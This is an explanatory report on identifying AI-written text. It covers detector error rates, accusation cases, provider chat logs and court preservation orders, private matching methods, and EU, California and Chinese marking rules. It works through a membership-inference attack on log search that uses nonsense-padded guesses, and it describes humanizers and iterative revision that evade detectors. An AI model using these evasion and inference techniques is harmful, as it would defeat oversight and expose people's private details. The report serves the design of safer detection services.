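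An expert witness should report the likelihood ratio and leave the base rate to the court, because the right base rate depends on the other evidence in the case. Two experts with the same test result could honestly put the probability that a model wrote the document at 45% and 95% if they started from different base rates. A fair wording would be "this result is about 80 times more likely if a model wrote the document than if a person did".

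### Two people accused on detector evidence

Orion Newby was a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York when his professor gave his history essay a zero in November 2024. Turnitin had scored it as 100% AI-generated. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors that found no AI writing. The university upheld the accusation, ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal.

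He sued, and on 28 January 2026 a judge annulled the finding as "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear his record. According to the ruling (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*), a later email from the professor had undermined his own accusation, and the university had ignored the other detectors' results, denied Newby an adviser of his choice, and let the official who made the decision also decide the appeal. The judge didn't rule on whether Turnitin was accurate or whether Newby had used AI. Newsday reports that the university defended the detector as reliable and said the professor had also relied on his experience of grading thousands of papers. Newby's mother said the family had spent a six-figure sum on legal costs.

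If each of the three detectors were as good as the example test and made its errors independently, one flag and two passes would together have a likelihood ratio of 80 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 3. With a base rate of 20%, that gives a probability of about 45%. Nobody established the detectors' real error rates for essays like Newby's, so the true probability could be well above or below 45%. The example still shows how much evidence the university left out when it considered only one score.

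The other dispute involved the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza, who won the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing in 2026 with "The Blue Fighter". The Atlantic then reported that Pangram had labelled the whole story AI-generated except for a quotation from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI. Some people on social media asked whether such accusations unfairly target Black authors (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*).

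The prize's trustees reviewed the case for a month. They interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator examined the metadata of his drafts. The Caine Prize's *Press* page describes four Word documents with up to 27 hours of writing and editing between them. On 11 November the trustees announced that they had found no evidence that generative AI produced the story, and that the award stood. They also said that detectors alone cannot reliably determine authorship.

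The weight that drafts deserve is disputed. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, describes a novelist whose agent dropped her after a British publisher ran her manuscript through Pangram. She had shown 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans. Friedman argues that a writer can use AI at every stage of revision, so a series of drafts doesn't rule out AI use.

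The objection is right that drafts are not proof, but they still have value as evidence. Their likelihood ratio depends on how much more often unaided writers have such drafts than people who used AI. Dated files with many hours of small changes are harder to fake than a few tidy versions, and a forensic examination can often tell the two apart. Pangram's flag is also strong evidence if its false positive rate on short stories is as low as in published tests of other genres. The trustees had to weigh the drafts against the flag, and "no evidence that AI produced the story" is a more careful finding than a certificate that the author had no help.

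### False confidence and the people who only edited

Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, argues that these tools may leave people worse off by creating false confidence in content marked as genuine. A reader who learns that most AI companies mark their text may assume that unmarked text is human. By this report's arithmetic, though, a missing mark might lower the probability that the text is AI-generated only from 20% to 13%.

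The usual reply is to limit what the public sees. Microsoft's researchers recommend that checking services show only high-confidence results, according to Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026). That would stop a service from treating a missing mark as proof that a person made something, but it wouldn't stop people from misreading an accurate result. In the researchers' example, someone makes a tiny AI edit to a genuine photograph and attaches an accurate credential so that viewers doubt the whole picture.

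The complaint about editing is harder to answer. Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, gives the example of an analyst who spends a week on research and then asks a model to make her English sound natural. The model may choose every word of the final version, and a watermark can't show that the thinking was hers. Such cases are common. Bologa cites a British Council estimate that English has about four second-language speakers for every native one.

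A detector can flag more students who edited honestly than students who cheated. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 64% of older abstracts that a model had only improved. After they ran AI-written and AI-improved abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors, fewer than 4% were still flagged. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 students polish their own essays with AI, as their rules allow, and 100 hand in AI drafts, half of them humanized. If Pangram flagged these essays at the same rates as the abstracts, it would flag about 128 of the students who polished their own work and 51 of those who handed in AI drafts. Roughly seven flags in ten would fall on students who had followed the rules.

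Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia accept most of this and conclude that institutions are testing for the wrong thing. They would ask whether the evidence fits a permitted use of AI better than a forbidden one, and would count a flag on permitted editing as a false positive. Writers would declare which tool they used and for what, and the institution would check whether the text fits the declaration. The scheme is hard to carry out because rules are vague and people conceal what they do. Writers will also declare less if they suspect that a declaration invites an investigation.

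Giving up detectors wouldn't end the accusations either, because teachers and editors would still have suspicions. The Washington State memo cites research in which even people experienced with AI wrongly flagged at least 4% of human texts. A classifier with a lower measured error rate on similar texts is better, provided that its result only starts an inquiry. Even then, the analyst with the polished report may have to explain herself, while someone who humanized a chatbot's draft probably won't.

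## Protecting users when outputs are recorded or checked

To search its log for the bus-lane letter, a provider must store the conversations of everyone who uses its models, almost all of whom have no connection to the letter. A classifier doesn't need a log, but the editor has to send the letter to the classifier's operator, even though the reader who submitted it may have written every word.

### Who learns what from each check

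| Method | What someone must store about users in general | What the operator of the check receives | What a positive result reveals about the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log search | Everyone's outputs, and often their prompts and account details | The letter | That the provider's model produced the words; possibly the account, time and prompt |
| Credential | Nothing, unless the signer keeps manifests in a repository | Nothing, if a program on the editor's computer reads the file | Whatever the signer wrote into it |
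| Watermark | Nothing but the key | The letter | That the provider's model processed the text |
| Classifier | Nothing | The letter | That its wording resembles AI text |

A credential can reveal more than the sender expects, because the C2PA format can record the time, the software and the user's prompt. If a credential recorded the prompt "object to the bus lanes but don't mention that I own the car park", every copy of the PDF would contain it. The large providers have avoided this. OpenAI states that its provenance signals do not identify who created the content, and Anthropic's marks don't either. Outsiders can't verify this for the watermark, because text from a provider that secretly gave each customer a different key would look the same to anyone without the keys.

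With a classifier, the person at risk is the one under suspicion. The editor can delete the name and address before she pastes in the letter, but the text may still identify its writer. The writer Kelsey Piper gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 125 words of an unpublished political column, and it named her as the author. SFist (2026) reports that a friend got the same result on a separate computer, which makes it unlikely that the model was reading her account details. Unlike most people who write to newspapers, Piper has published a great deal for a model to learn from. A local columnist or councillor might be easier to recognise than most letter writers.

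The number of companies that see the letter also matters. Puccetti describes a central verifier that would first look for authentic metadata and, if it found none, send the text to every participating provider's detector. With ten providers, ten companies would receive a letter that a resident may have written without AI. If they kept the letters they received, they would create a second log, of people under suspicion. The editor can avoid this by running an open classifier on her own computer, although the open version of Pangram's classifier made far more errors on old web pages than on benchmark text.

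### Deletion settings and the right to erasure

How long OpenAI keeps a log depends on the customer, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). When a user on the Free, Plus or Pro plan deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it from the account at once and from its systems within 30 days, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. Administrators decide how long to keep chats for Enterprise and Edu customers. API logs expire after 30 days, and OpenAI keeps none for customers with a Zero Data Retention agreement.

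How long Anthropic keeps data depends on a different choice, whether users let it train on their chats. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), it keeps the data for five years if they do and for 30 days if they don't. The training setting therefore also determines whether a log search could find a letter from several months ago.

These settings favour a sender who plans ahead. Someone who deletes the chat only has to wait a month before posting the letter, and a public relations agency with a Zero Data Retention contract could send forty letters the same day without leaving a record to find.

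In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies keep personal data only as long as their purpose requires, and it gives people a right to have their data erased. Krishna and colleagues argue that detecting AI text justifies overriding a deletion request for a time. They point to the exceptions to that right for freedom of expression and legal claims, and suggest that a legal obligation to keep records might one day provide another.

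The argument works better for one letter than for a whole log, because the exceptions apply only as far as keeping the data is necessary. If a councillor is suing over an accusation in a letter, the provider has a strong case for keeping its copy of that letter, but a much weaker one for keeping hundreds of millions of people's chats because one of them might someday matter. The AI Act doesn't obviously justify keeping the whole log either, since a provider can watermark its text without logging it.

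### The court order to keep deleted chats

In 2025 a New York court required OpenAI to keep a very large number of ChatGPT outputs even if users deleted them. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023 and wanted the outputs as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. At a conference in January 2025, she asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats users had asked it to delete. By May she had no assurance that it had done so or would, and the publishers had argued that the number of deleted chats was significant. On 13 May she therefore ordered the company to preserve and separate all output data it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

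It covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without a Zero Data Retention agreement. It did not cover Enterprise or Edu customers. OpenAI kept the saved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) lets OpenAI delete the saved chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom but requires it to keep the rest. An American who deleted a chat in June 2025 therefore could not count on it being erased. OpenAI also agreed to keep saving the outputs of accounts linked to 89 listed web domains, most of them news sites, wherever the users were. This preservation is far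 narrower because it is based on suspicion of particular accounts.

The publishers then sought the chats themselves. In November 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the company had drawn them at random from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business and API customers. OpenAI objected that nobody could demand tens of millions of private emails from Google without first narrowing the request to relevant emails. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, published that part of its letter to the judge.

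Removing personal details from the chats also caused a dispute. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports the publishers' allegation that the sample arrived in December with so much removed that the court found it unusable. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million outputs, from before OpenAI installed a filter against reciting articles and books.

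In July the publishers asked for sanctions. O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, quote a lawyer for the Daily News who accuses the company of misrepresenting for two years its ability to search its training data and logs. Citing testimony from an OpenAI engineer, the publishers say the company had already collected about 78 million anonymised chats to measure copying, and had a tool for detecting copied passages in ChatGPT's answers. If these allegations are true, searching chats for copied text at that scale was practical some years ago. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November 2026.

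### Warrants and human reviewers

Criminal investigators can ask for one person's records. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it described as the first known warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. US Homeland Security agents were investigating the suspected administrator of child abuse websites, who had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had shared some of his prompts. The warrant asked OpenAI for details of whoever had entered those prompts, including their other conversations and payment information. The agents were starting from a piece of text and asking for the account behind it, as the editor would like to do with her forty letters. They had identified their suspect by other means, so the case doesn't show how well such a search works.

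A provider's staff and contractors may also read logs. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

### Guessing what another user received

If a provider lets the public search its log, strangers can learn what is in other people's chats by submitting guesses and seeing whether they match. Researchers call this membership inference.

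Suppose the council publishes every objection to the bus lanes after blacking out personal details. In one 150-word letter, a resident explains that an illness prevents them from walking to the new stop, and the council hides the illness and the resident's surname. A chatbot wrote the letter, so the provider's log contains both missing words. A neighbour lists 40 illnesses and 200 local surnames. If the search finds only exact copies, the neighbour has to get both words right at once, which may take 40 × 200 = 8,000 guesses.

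A search for near matches looks safer. Suppose it reports a match when the word overlap with a stored text is above 0.75. The neighbour knows 148 of the 150 words, so every guess scores about 0.99 and is reported as a match, whichever illness it names.

But the neighbour can deliberately replace 36 of the known words with nonsense. That leaves 112 correct words and a score of 112/150, or 0.747, which gets a no. Adding the right illness raises the score to 113/150, or 0.753, which gets a yes. Because a single word now changes the answer, the neighbour can test the 40 illnesses first and then the 200 surnames. This takes at most 240 guesses, plus about eight to find how many words to replace. Tolerance for rewording makes log search useful against paraphrase, but here it cuts the number of guesses needed to find the private details by a factor of more than thirty.

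Krishna and colleagues foresaw the general problem and suggested several defences but tested none of them. One is to answer only yes or no, which hides the score, but the neighbour did not need the score.

Rate limits help more. At 20 searches a day, 8,000 guesses would take more than a year, though 248 would take less than two weeks. The neighbour could finish those 248 in two days by using ten internet addresses, so the provider should limit searches per verified person rather than per address.

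A minimum length stops someone from submitting a single sentence about a named person's illness. It also prevents guessing a text from scratch. A text with ten unknown details and 20 possibilities for each has about 10 trillion versions, and a stranger who knows nothing else about it can't narrow them down enough to test them one by one. A minimum length doesn't protect the redacted letter, which is already long enough.

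Restricting the service to teachers, editors and others who have signed an agreement would remove most casual snooping. A provider could also watch for suspicious patterns, such as someone submitting 240 versions of one letter, most of them full of nonsense. It would then have to keep the submitted texts, at least for a while, including those by people who never used its models.

The provider can also add a random amount to each score. If the standard deviation equals five words of the letter, the neighbour's one-word difference changes the chance of a yes only from about 46% to 54%, and telling those apart takes a few hundred searches for each illness. The noise would rarely change the editor's result, because an unaltered letter scores far from the threshold. This method is related to differential privacy, one of the protections that Krishna and colleagues mention, but is simpler. The provider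 still needs to limit the rate of searches.

Their other proposal is to remove private details from the log. If the stored copy has no surname and no illness, nobody can use it to confirm either. But BM25 gives names and unusual words the most weight, so removing them would make reworded letters harder to find. The publishers' complaint about their 20 million chats suggests that a thorough clean-up can make a log much less useful.

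### Storing less than the text

A provider could store a fingerprint of each output and delete the text. A hash of the whole output takes only 32 bytes, but if someone changes even one comma, the text no longer matches it.

Bhayani, in *Bloom Filter Emerged as Key Evidence in OpenAI Copyright Dispute*, describes the usual remedy, which is to hash overlapping chunks of five to ten words, moving along one word at a time. With eight-word chunks, the 150-word letter has 143 of them. If each word has a chance e of changing, the share of chunks that survive is

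(1 − e)^8.

When a tenth of the words change, about 62 of the chunks (43%) remain unchanged. When a quarter change, about 14 chunks remain, which is still enough to recognise the letter. After DIPPER has replaced 60% of the words, probably none remain. Chunk hashes can therefore replace the full text for detecting copying and light editing, but not heavy paraphrasing.

They are also easier to guess. "The new stop because I have multiple sclerosis" is one chunk, and a thief with a copy of the hashes could try 40 illnesses in that phrase in a fraction of a second, with no rate limit. A provider can prevent this by mixing a secret key into every hash, as long as nobody steals the key as well. The provider can still test any guess, and a court could compel it to.

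The tool in the publishers' allegations used a Bloom filter, which stores hashes compactly as a long row of bits. Each stored chunk of text switches on several bits. Software checks a new chunk by seeing whether all its bits are on, so it never misses a stored chunk but occasionally reports one that isn't there. Bhayani infers that OpenAI loaded the filter with chunks of news articles and checked ChatGPT's answers against it. A filter loaded this way holds no information about users.

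For attribution, a provider would have to do the reverse and load the filter with users' outputs. A filter with a false positive rate of f needs 1.44 × log₂(1/f) bits per chunk. Krishna and colleagues' estimate of ChatGPT's monthly output in 2023 works out at roughly 740 billion chunks. With a false positive rate of one in a million, a filter holding them would take up about 2.6 terabytes, around half the space of the text itself.

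So a Bloom filter helps with privacy rather than storage, but it has drawbacks. Different chats share the same bits, so the provider can't remove one user's chat from an ordinary Bloom filter. It could start a new filter every day and discard each after 30 days, but a user who wanted their data deleted tomorrow would still have to wait. The filter also doesn't store prompts or accounts. The provider could give the editor a date, but it could no longer use the prompt to tell whether its model wrote the letter or someone pasted it in.

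Embeddings handle rewording better, but they reveal more of the original text than they seem to. In 2023, Morris and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct texts from their embeddings. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word, but far fewer 128-token passages. They also recovered full names from the embeddings of clinical notes. A 200-token letter might not be fully recoverable from its embedding, but a provider should protect the embedding as carefully as the letter.

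Keeping records only briefly is the least technical remedy, and it protects users even against theft and court orders. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, University of Vermont lecturer Ryan Kriger says, "You don't retain the data for longer than you need it for." Thirty days is long enough for an editor who receives a letter on Friday about an article from Tuesday, but far too short for someone like Orion Newby, whose court ruling came fourteen months after he received a zero.

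Letting people ask for a record to be kept would deal with many of those cases. If the editor or the sender disputes a letter within the 30 days, the provider could keep the matching entry until the dispute ends and let everything else expire. It would then keep one person's chat longer than usual, whereas the 2025 order covered almost everyone's.

### Matching without showing the letter or the log

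Cryptography allows two parties to compare texts without showing them to each other. In one common method, the editor's computer hashes a chunk x of the letter to get H(x) and raises it to a secret power a. The provider raises the result to its own secret power b and returns it, and her computer then removes a:

H(x)^a → H(x)^(ab) → H(x)^b.

The provider has seen only a scrambled number. The editor now holds H(x)^b and can look for it in a list of the provider's hashed chunks, each raised to the power b. She learns whether the chunk is there and nothing about the other entries. Each further guess needs the provider's b, so the provider can still limit how many she tests.

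This kind of matching has run on billions of entries, though not on chat logs. In 2019 Google researchers described a browser extension that used it to check people's logins against more than four billion leaked usernames and passwords. Logins are short strings that must match exactly. Checking a letter would take a comparison for each of its 143 chunks, and heavy rewording would prevent a match.

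Searching privately by meaning is harder. Tiptoe, a search engine that Henzinger and colleagues built in 2023, compares encrypted embeddings, so its servers never see the query. It searched 360 million web pages in 2.7 seconds with 45 servers, using 145 seconds of processor time and 57 megabytes of traffic per query. On a standard test, the best answer ranked about eighth on average, which is good enough for someone browsing a list but poor when only the closest match counts. Tiptoe also protects only the person searching. Its pages were public, and it returns scores for many of them at once. On a chat log, the person searching would learn far more from those scores than whether there was a match.

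Hiding the letter from the provider also removes a defence, because a provider that can't read the queries can't notice that somebody has sent 240 versions of the same letter and has to rely on counting them. An ordinary search with restricted access seems better for a letter that its writer wanted the newspaper to print, since the editor loses little by showing it to a provider. A law firm checking a client's confidential statement would have more reason to use encryption.

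## Building and governing a verification service

An editor who is willing to show the bus-lane letter to a provider still has to work out which one to ask. Anthropic can test only for Claude's watermark and Mistral only for its own, so in December 2026 she would have to apply to some companies, use another's public page and skip those that offer nothing. A verification service lets outsiders check whether content carries a provider's mark or matches its records. If a single service covered every provider, she would only have to ask once, but someone has to build it, pay for it and decide who may use it.

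### What each method needs

| Method | What someone must hold | Continuing work | What providers must agree on | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log search | A searchable copy of every output, perhaps hundreds of terabytes a month for the largest providers | Running searches, vetting requests, deleting old entries | A query format, a matching threshold and a retention period | Every provider |
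| Credential | A private key and certificate for each signer, plus a shared list of trusted certificate authorities | Guarding keys and revoking stolen ones | A metadata format, which C2PA already supplies | Providers, makers of document software, and platforms that might strip metadata |
| Watermark | Each provider's secret keys, for as long as anyone might question old text | Running the detector and vetting its users | How to send queries and report results | Every provider, and every company that runs a model with its own key |
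| Classifier | A large collection of human and AI texts for training | Retraining after major model releases | Nothing | Only the classifier's developer |

A classifier is the easiest method to launch because its developer needs nobody's permission. For the other methods, getting companies to agree is harder than getting the hardware. Puccetti estimates that the step in marking text that needs the most computation is calculating a model's probabilities. This takes about as much computation as generating one token, although some techniques repeat it many times. Logging needs a separate database, but standard search software can handle it. Puccetti would make providers pay, since only they can run their own models, and would charge users nothing.

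Cooperation is easier inside one institution. Puccetti expects schools to increasingly use self-contained AI systems with logs that tutors can open. A school's log would be small enough to make false matches rare, and students would know about it from the start. But it would not include text from a chatbot that a student used at home.

### One letter, two designs

Puccetti's study for the European Commission proposes a central verifier that a trusted authority would run and providers could join voluntarily. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have joined, and the editor pastes in the letter.

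The verifier first looks for signed metadata. If the editor had uploaded a PDF with an authentic credential, she would see the credential's contents and the check would end there. Pasted text has no such metadata, so the verifier sends the letter to all four companies. The verifier holds no watermark keys and runs no tests itself. Each company tests the letter with its own detector, and the editor sees on one page that OpenAI found its watermark and the others found nothing.

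C2PA credentials can record human work as well as AI output, so authentic metadata alone does not show that AI generated the text, although Puccetti treats it as assurance of this. The verifier would have to check the signature and read what the credential records about the source.

Participants in a workshop for the study thought that a single standard might demand too much of providers. Puccetti therefore also describes a decentralised version, in which several third parties run their own verifiers and an overarching authority decides which ones to trust. If a press association's verifier covered Anthropic and Mistral, and a university's covered OpenAI and Google, the editor might try the press association, get two negative answers and stop there, even though the letter came from ChatGPT. Each verifier would therefore need to list the providers it covers beside every negative result. But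 providers would face fewer common requirements, and no single body would see every letter that somebody found suspicious.

Either design runs more tests on each letter, which raises the chance of a false flag. Keeping the overall false positive rate at 1% requires a stricter threshold for each detector, which lowers the detection rate. The table shows the effect for the simplified one-round watermark, where about 62% of the tokens in a marked text are favoured.

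| Keys tested | False positives allowed per key | Detection rate at 200 tokens | Detection rate at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 85% | 99% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 56% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 7% | 48% |

There could plausibly be ten thousand keys, because organisations that host Mistral's software themselves set their own secret keys, and any company that runs an open-weight model can do the same. A verifier that tried them all would miss nearly every letter as short as the editor's.

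### What the EU requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The Commission published guidelines on the article on 20 July 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026), and the obligations took effect on 2 August.

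Systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) attributes this four-month extension to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, notes that most of the chatbots people used in the summer were in this group. Mistral announced its marking system on the day the extension ended.

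The Act exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, but Puccetti notes that the Act doesn't define assistive use. Anthropic's watermark doesn't follow the exemption. Stan (2026) observes in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the watermark can flag text that Claude only proofread, while a publisher may run a fully AI-written article without a label. This is because the separate duty to label text on matters of public interest doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The resident who sent the letter probably has no labelling duty either, since the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

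The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out specific measures for meeting the general duty. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 June. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission says about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories can rely on the Code to show compliance, while other companies must convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

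The Code's signatories must add both a watermark and signed, time-stamped metadata to files that can hold metadata, such as PDFs. Free-form text needs only the watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens.

The editor's letter is almost exactly at that limit. A provider can't be sure how long an answer will be when its model starts writing, so the simplest policy is to watermark every answer from the first token. The original answer may also have been longer than the letter, because the sender may have deleted a greeting or a closing offer of help. The letter may therefore carry a watermark even if the law didn't require one.

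A provider could watermark every letter just above the legal length limit and still fail to detect about one in five, since OpenAI's detector catches only about 80% of unedited passages at that length. The Code requires signatories to measure and report their error rates but sets no minimum detection rate. It acknowledges that watermarks work less well on shorter text and, to compensate, lets providers restrict who may use the detector.

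### Why logging became optional

The first draft of the Code, from December 2025, required providers to set up logging or fingerprinting "where necessary" to cover the weaknesses of metadata and watermarks, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). Log search withstands rewording much better than a watermark, so this would have helped editors with reworded text, where they most need help. By March 2026, the measure was optional.

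The European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) contains two possible explanations for making logging voluntary. The measure on logging cites trade-offs with privacy and security, and problems of scale and cost. The experts who chaired the drafting also wrote in their introduction that they had made voluntary any element of the first draft that went beyond the AI Act's obligations. They didn't name logging, but the reason fits, since Article 50(2) requires providers to mark their output and logging doesn't mark it.

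The limits of the Act seem more likely to be the main reason, because the cost and privacy problems were already obvious in December. But hundreds of participants commented between the two drafts, and their objections may have had more influence than the introduction suggests.

The final Code keeps logging optional, but logging or fingerprinting alone isn't enough to comply. A signatory that logs outputs must give users control over what it logs and how long it keeps the entries, and must delete them as soon as they have served their purpose. The Code creates no general duty to keep prompts.

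These conditions protect users but weaken the log as evidence. A sender who wants to hide the letter's origin could decline logging. Without the prompt, the provider would also struggle to recognise a planted letter. Such a log would mostly help people who want to prove where a text came from.

In its *Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (2026), the human rights organisation WITNESS argued that the drafters had given up transparency about AI systems to protect people's privacy, when they could have had both. It wanted the Code to require provenance metadata about tools, models and operations, and to protect by default anything that could identify a person. This division would be harder to apply to a log of outputs, because a provider can leave out the user's account but a logged letter may still mention the writer's illness or street.

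### Finding the right detector

By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together in at least one of four ways. They can adopt a standard method for querying one another's detectors, much as in Puccetti's designs, or build a shared detector through a consortium that other signatories may join. They can also put a "signpost" in the content, a mark that anyone can read and that identifies which detector to query, or use any other solution that works comparably well.

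A signpost would avoid the need to test thousands of keys. If the letter's signpost pointed to Mistral, the editor would need only one test, at the ordinary threshold, and only Mistral would see the letter.

But a short text has little room for a second watermark, and one that anyone can read is easy to copy or remove. The second draft required a public watermark in images, audio and video but not in text, and acknowledged that it could not guarantee security. The final Code requires any such watermark to leave the provider's other watermarks robust. For text as short as the letter, a common query system therefore looks more practical, even though it needs stricter thresholds.

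### Who may use the detectors

| Provider | Who can test text for its watermark | How they get access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, plus some businesses checking their own output | By request, during a private preview |
| OpenAI | Approved researchers and expert organisations | By application, case by case |
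| Mistral | Anyone | A public page or an API |

The editor can apply to Anthropic as a member of the media. Her chances with OpenAI depend on whether it considers a newspaper an expert organisation. The resident who sent the letter can use only Mistral's page, so someone wrongly accused of using Claude or ChatGPT would have to ask an approved organisation to run the test.

OpenAI doesn't restrict all its checks in this way. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes its public tool for verifying images and audio. Rijo reports that the company kept the text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives".

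The second draft of the Code would have required free access for people exposed to the content. The final version keeps this as the general rule, but it lets providers limit text watermark detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, including the media and educational organisations. Signatories must give those experts access. The restriction must end once more reliable detectors become the state of the art, but there is much room to dispute when that has happened.

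Supporters of open access can point to Article 50(5), which requires that people receive clear information by the time they first encounter the content. Ball calls the current arrangement "Machine-Only Transparency" because a provider can comply with the marking rule without telling the reader anything. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, whose work inspired one of the main watermarking methods, was "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" by the lack of effective public detection tools. Open access would also let outsiders check the companies' error rates. OpenAI's plan to open-source its watermarking technology could partly allow this, because researchers could test the method with their own keys.

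A public detector would produce many false accusations. At a 1% false positive rate, it would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million human-written texts submitted. In an article for CEPA, Bologa warns that an employer might doubt that an employee wrote a report, or a recruiter might discount a cover letter, when the watermark shows only that AI was involved in producing the text. Universities have a stronger reason to check. Bologa cites a University of Reading study in which 94% of fully AI-written exam answers escaped detection. But universities already qualify for expert access under the Code.

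A public detector also lets people revise a text until it is no longer flagged. OpenAI and Anthropic have reason to worry about this, though Mistral has accepted the risk.

Two thresholds would be a better compromise than closing the detector to the public. The public page could report a watermark only when the false positive risk was below one in a million, while approved users could see the full score. In the one-round scheme, the public page would find 7% of marked 200-token letters and 48% of 400-token ones, but over 99% of 1,000-token articles. An evader who passed the public test couldn't be sure of passing the editor's. The page would have to answer "too short to tell" for most letters, since many readers would take "no watermark found" to mean that a person wrote the text. Forgers could still use a positive result to confirm that their imitation had worked.

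Approved users need the score too. The second draft required an indication of confidence with each result where feasible, but the final Code's rules on presenting results don't. They require signatories to show whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique. The editor would therefore see no difference between a result just above the threshold and one far above it, unless the provider chose to show it.

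Other rules in the Code would help if a dispute reached court. A user can ask for a signed copy of the result with a timestamp, a hash of the submitted text and an identifier for the detector, so both sides can confirm which version of the letter the editor tested. A signatory that replaces its detector must make sure the new one recognises older marks, and one that closes down must hand its detector to the authorities; otherwise, a letter from 2026 could become impossible to check by 2031.

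Signatories must also provide the detector for free, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if the detector is expensive to run. Media organisations never have to pay. The provider must delete the submitted text after each test.

### Marks inside an open-weight model

The AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark their output, so a company that builds a letter-writing service on an open-weight model must mark the text it generates. Someone who runs the same model at home isn't providing a service, and their software might not add a watermark.

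The Code encourages model developers to add watermarking at the model level. For open licences, a warning in the documentation not to strip metadata is enough to satisfy its rule against removing marks. A developer that follows the Code still can't control what users do with a model after they download it.

Puccetti recommends building the watermark into these models' parameters, an approach called structural marking. One way is to run a model with ordinary watermarking software, collect a large amount of its output, and train the model on it. The model gradually becomes more likely to produce the words that the key favours. Anyone who downloads it then generates marked text without extra software, and the developer can test a letter with the original key.

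*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can learn watermarks in this way. But further training on ordinary text removed the watermark, and watermarks that distorted the writing less took many more examples to learn.

Some marks are hard to learn partly because there are so many possible contexts. If the favoured words depend on the previous four tokens and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10^18 possible contexts, and training can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A shorter window would make the pattern easier for both the model and a forger to learn.

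Puccetti rates structural marking below other methods for effectiveness, robustness and reliability, but still considers it the best fit for open-weight models. That seems right, provided it isn't expected to stop determined evaders. Many people who download a model will never retrain it, so the watermark could remain in the text they generate. Someone who wants to avoid the watermark can retrain the model or choose an unmarked one, and a verification service then can't use a watermark to identify the developer.

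### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to offer a free public detection tool. The tool must work for images, video and audio, but the law doesn't cover text. A later law, AB 853, delayed SB 942's start to 2 August 2026.

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, cover text and rely more on visible labels. Providers of chatbots and writing tools must add a visible notice as well as the metadata described earlier. If a user asks for text without the visible label, the provider may supply it after making the user responsible for labelling, but must then keep records, including who received the text, for at least six months.

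| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the marking rule cover text? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main mark | Watermark for free text; metadata and watermark for files | Hidden disclosure in images, video and audio | Visible label, plus metadata in files |
| Public detection tool | Required in general, but providers may restrict text watermark detectors | Required for covered media | Platforms check uploads for labels |
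| Log of outputs | Optional | Not required | Records required when a user receives unlabelled content |

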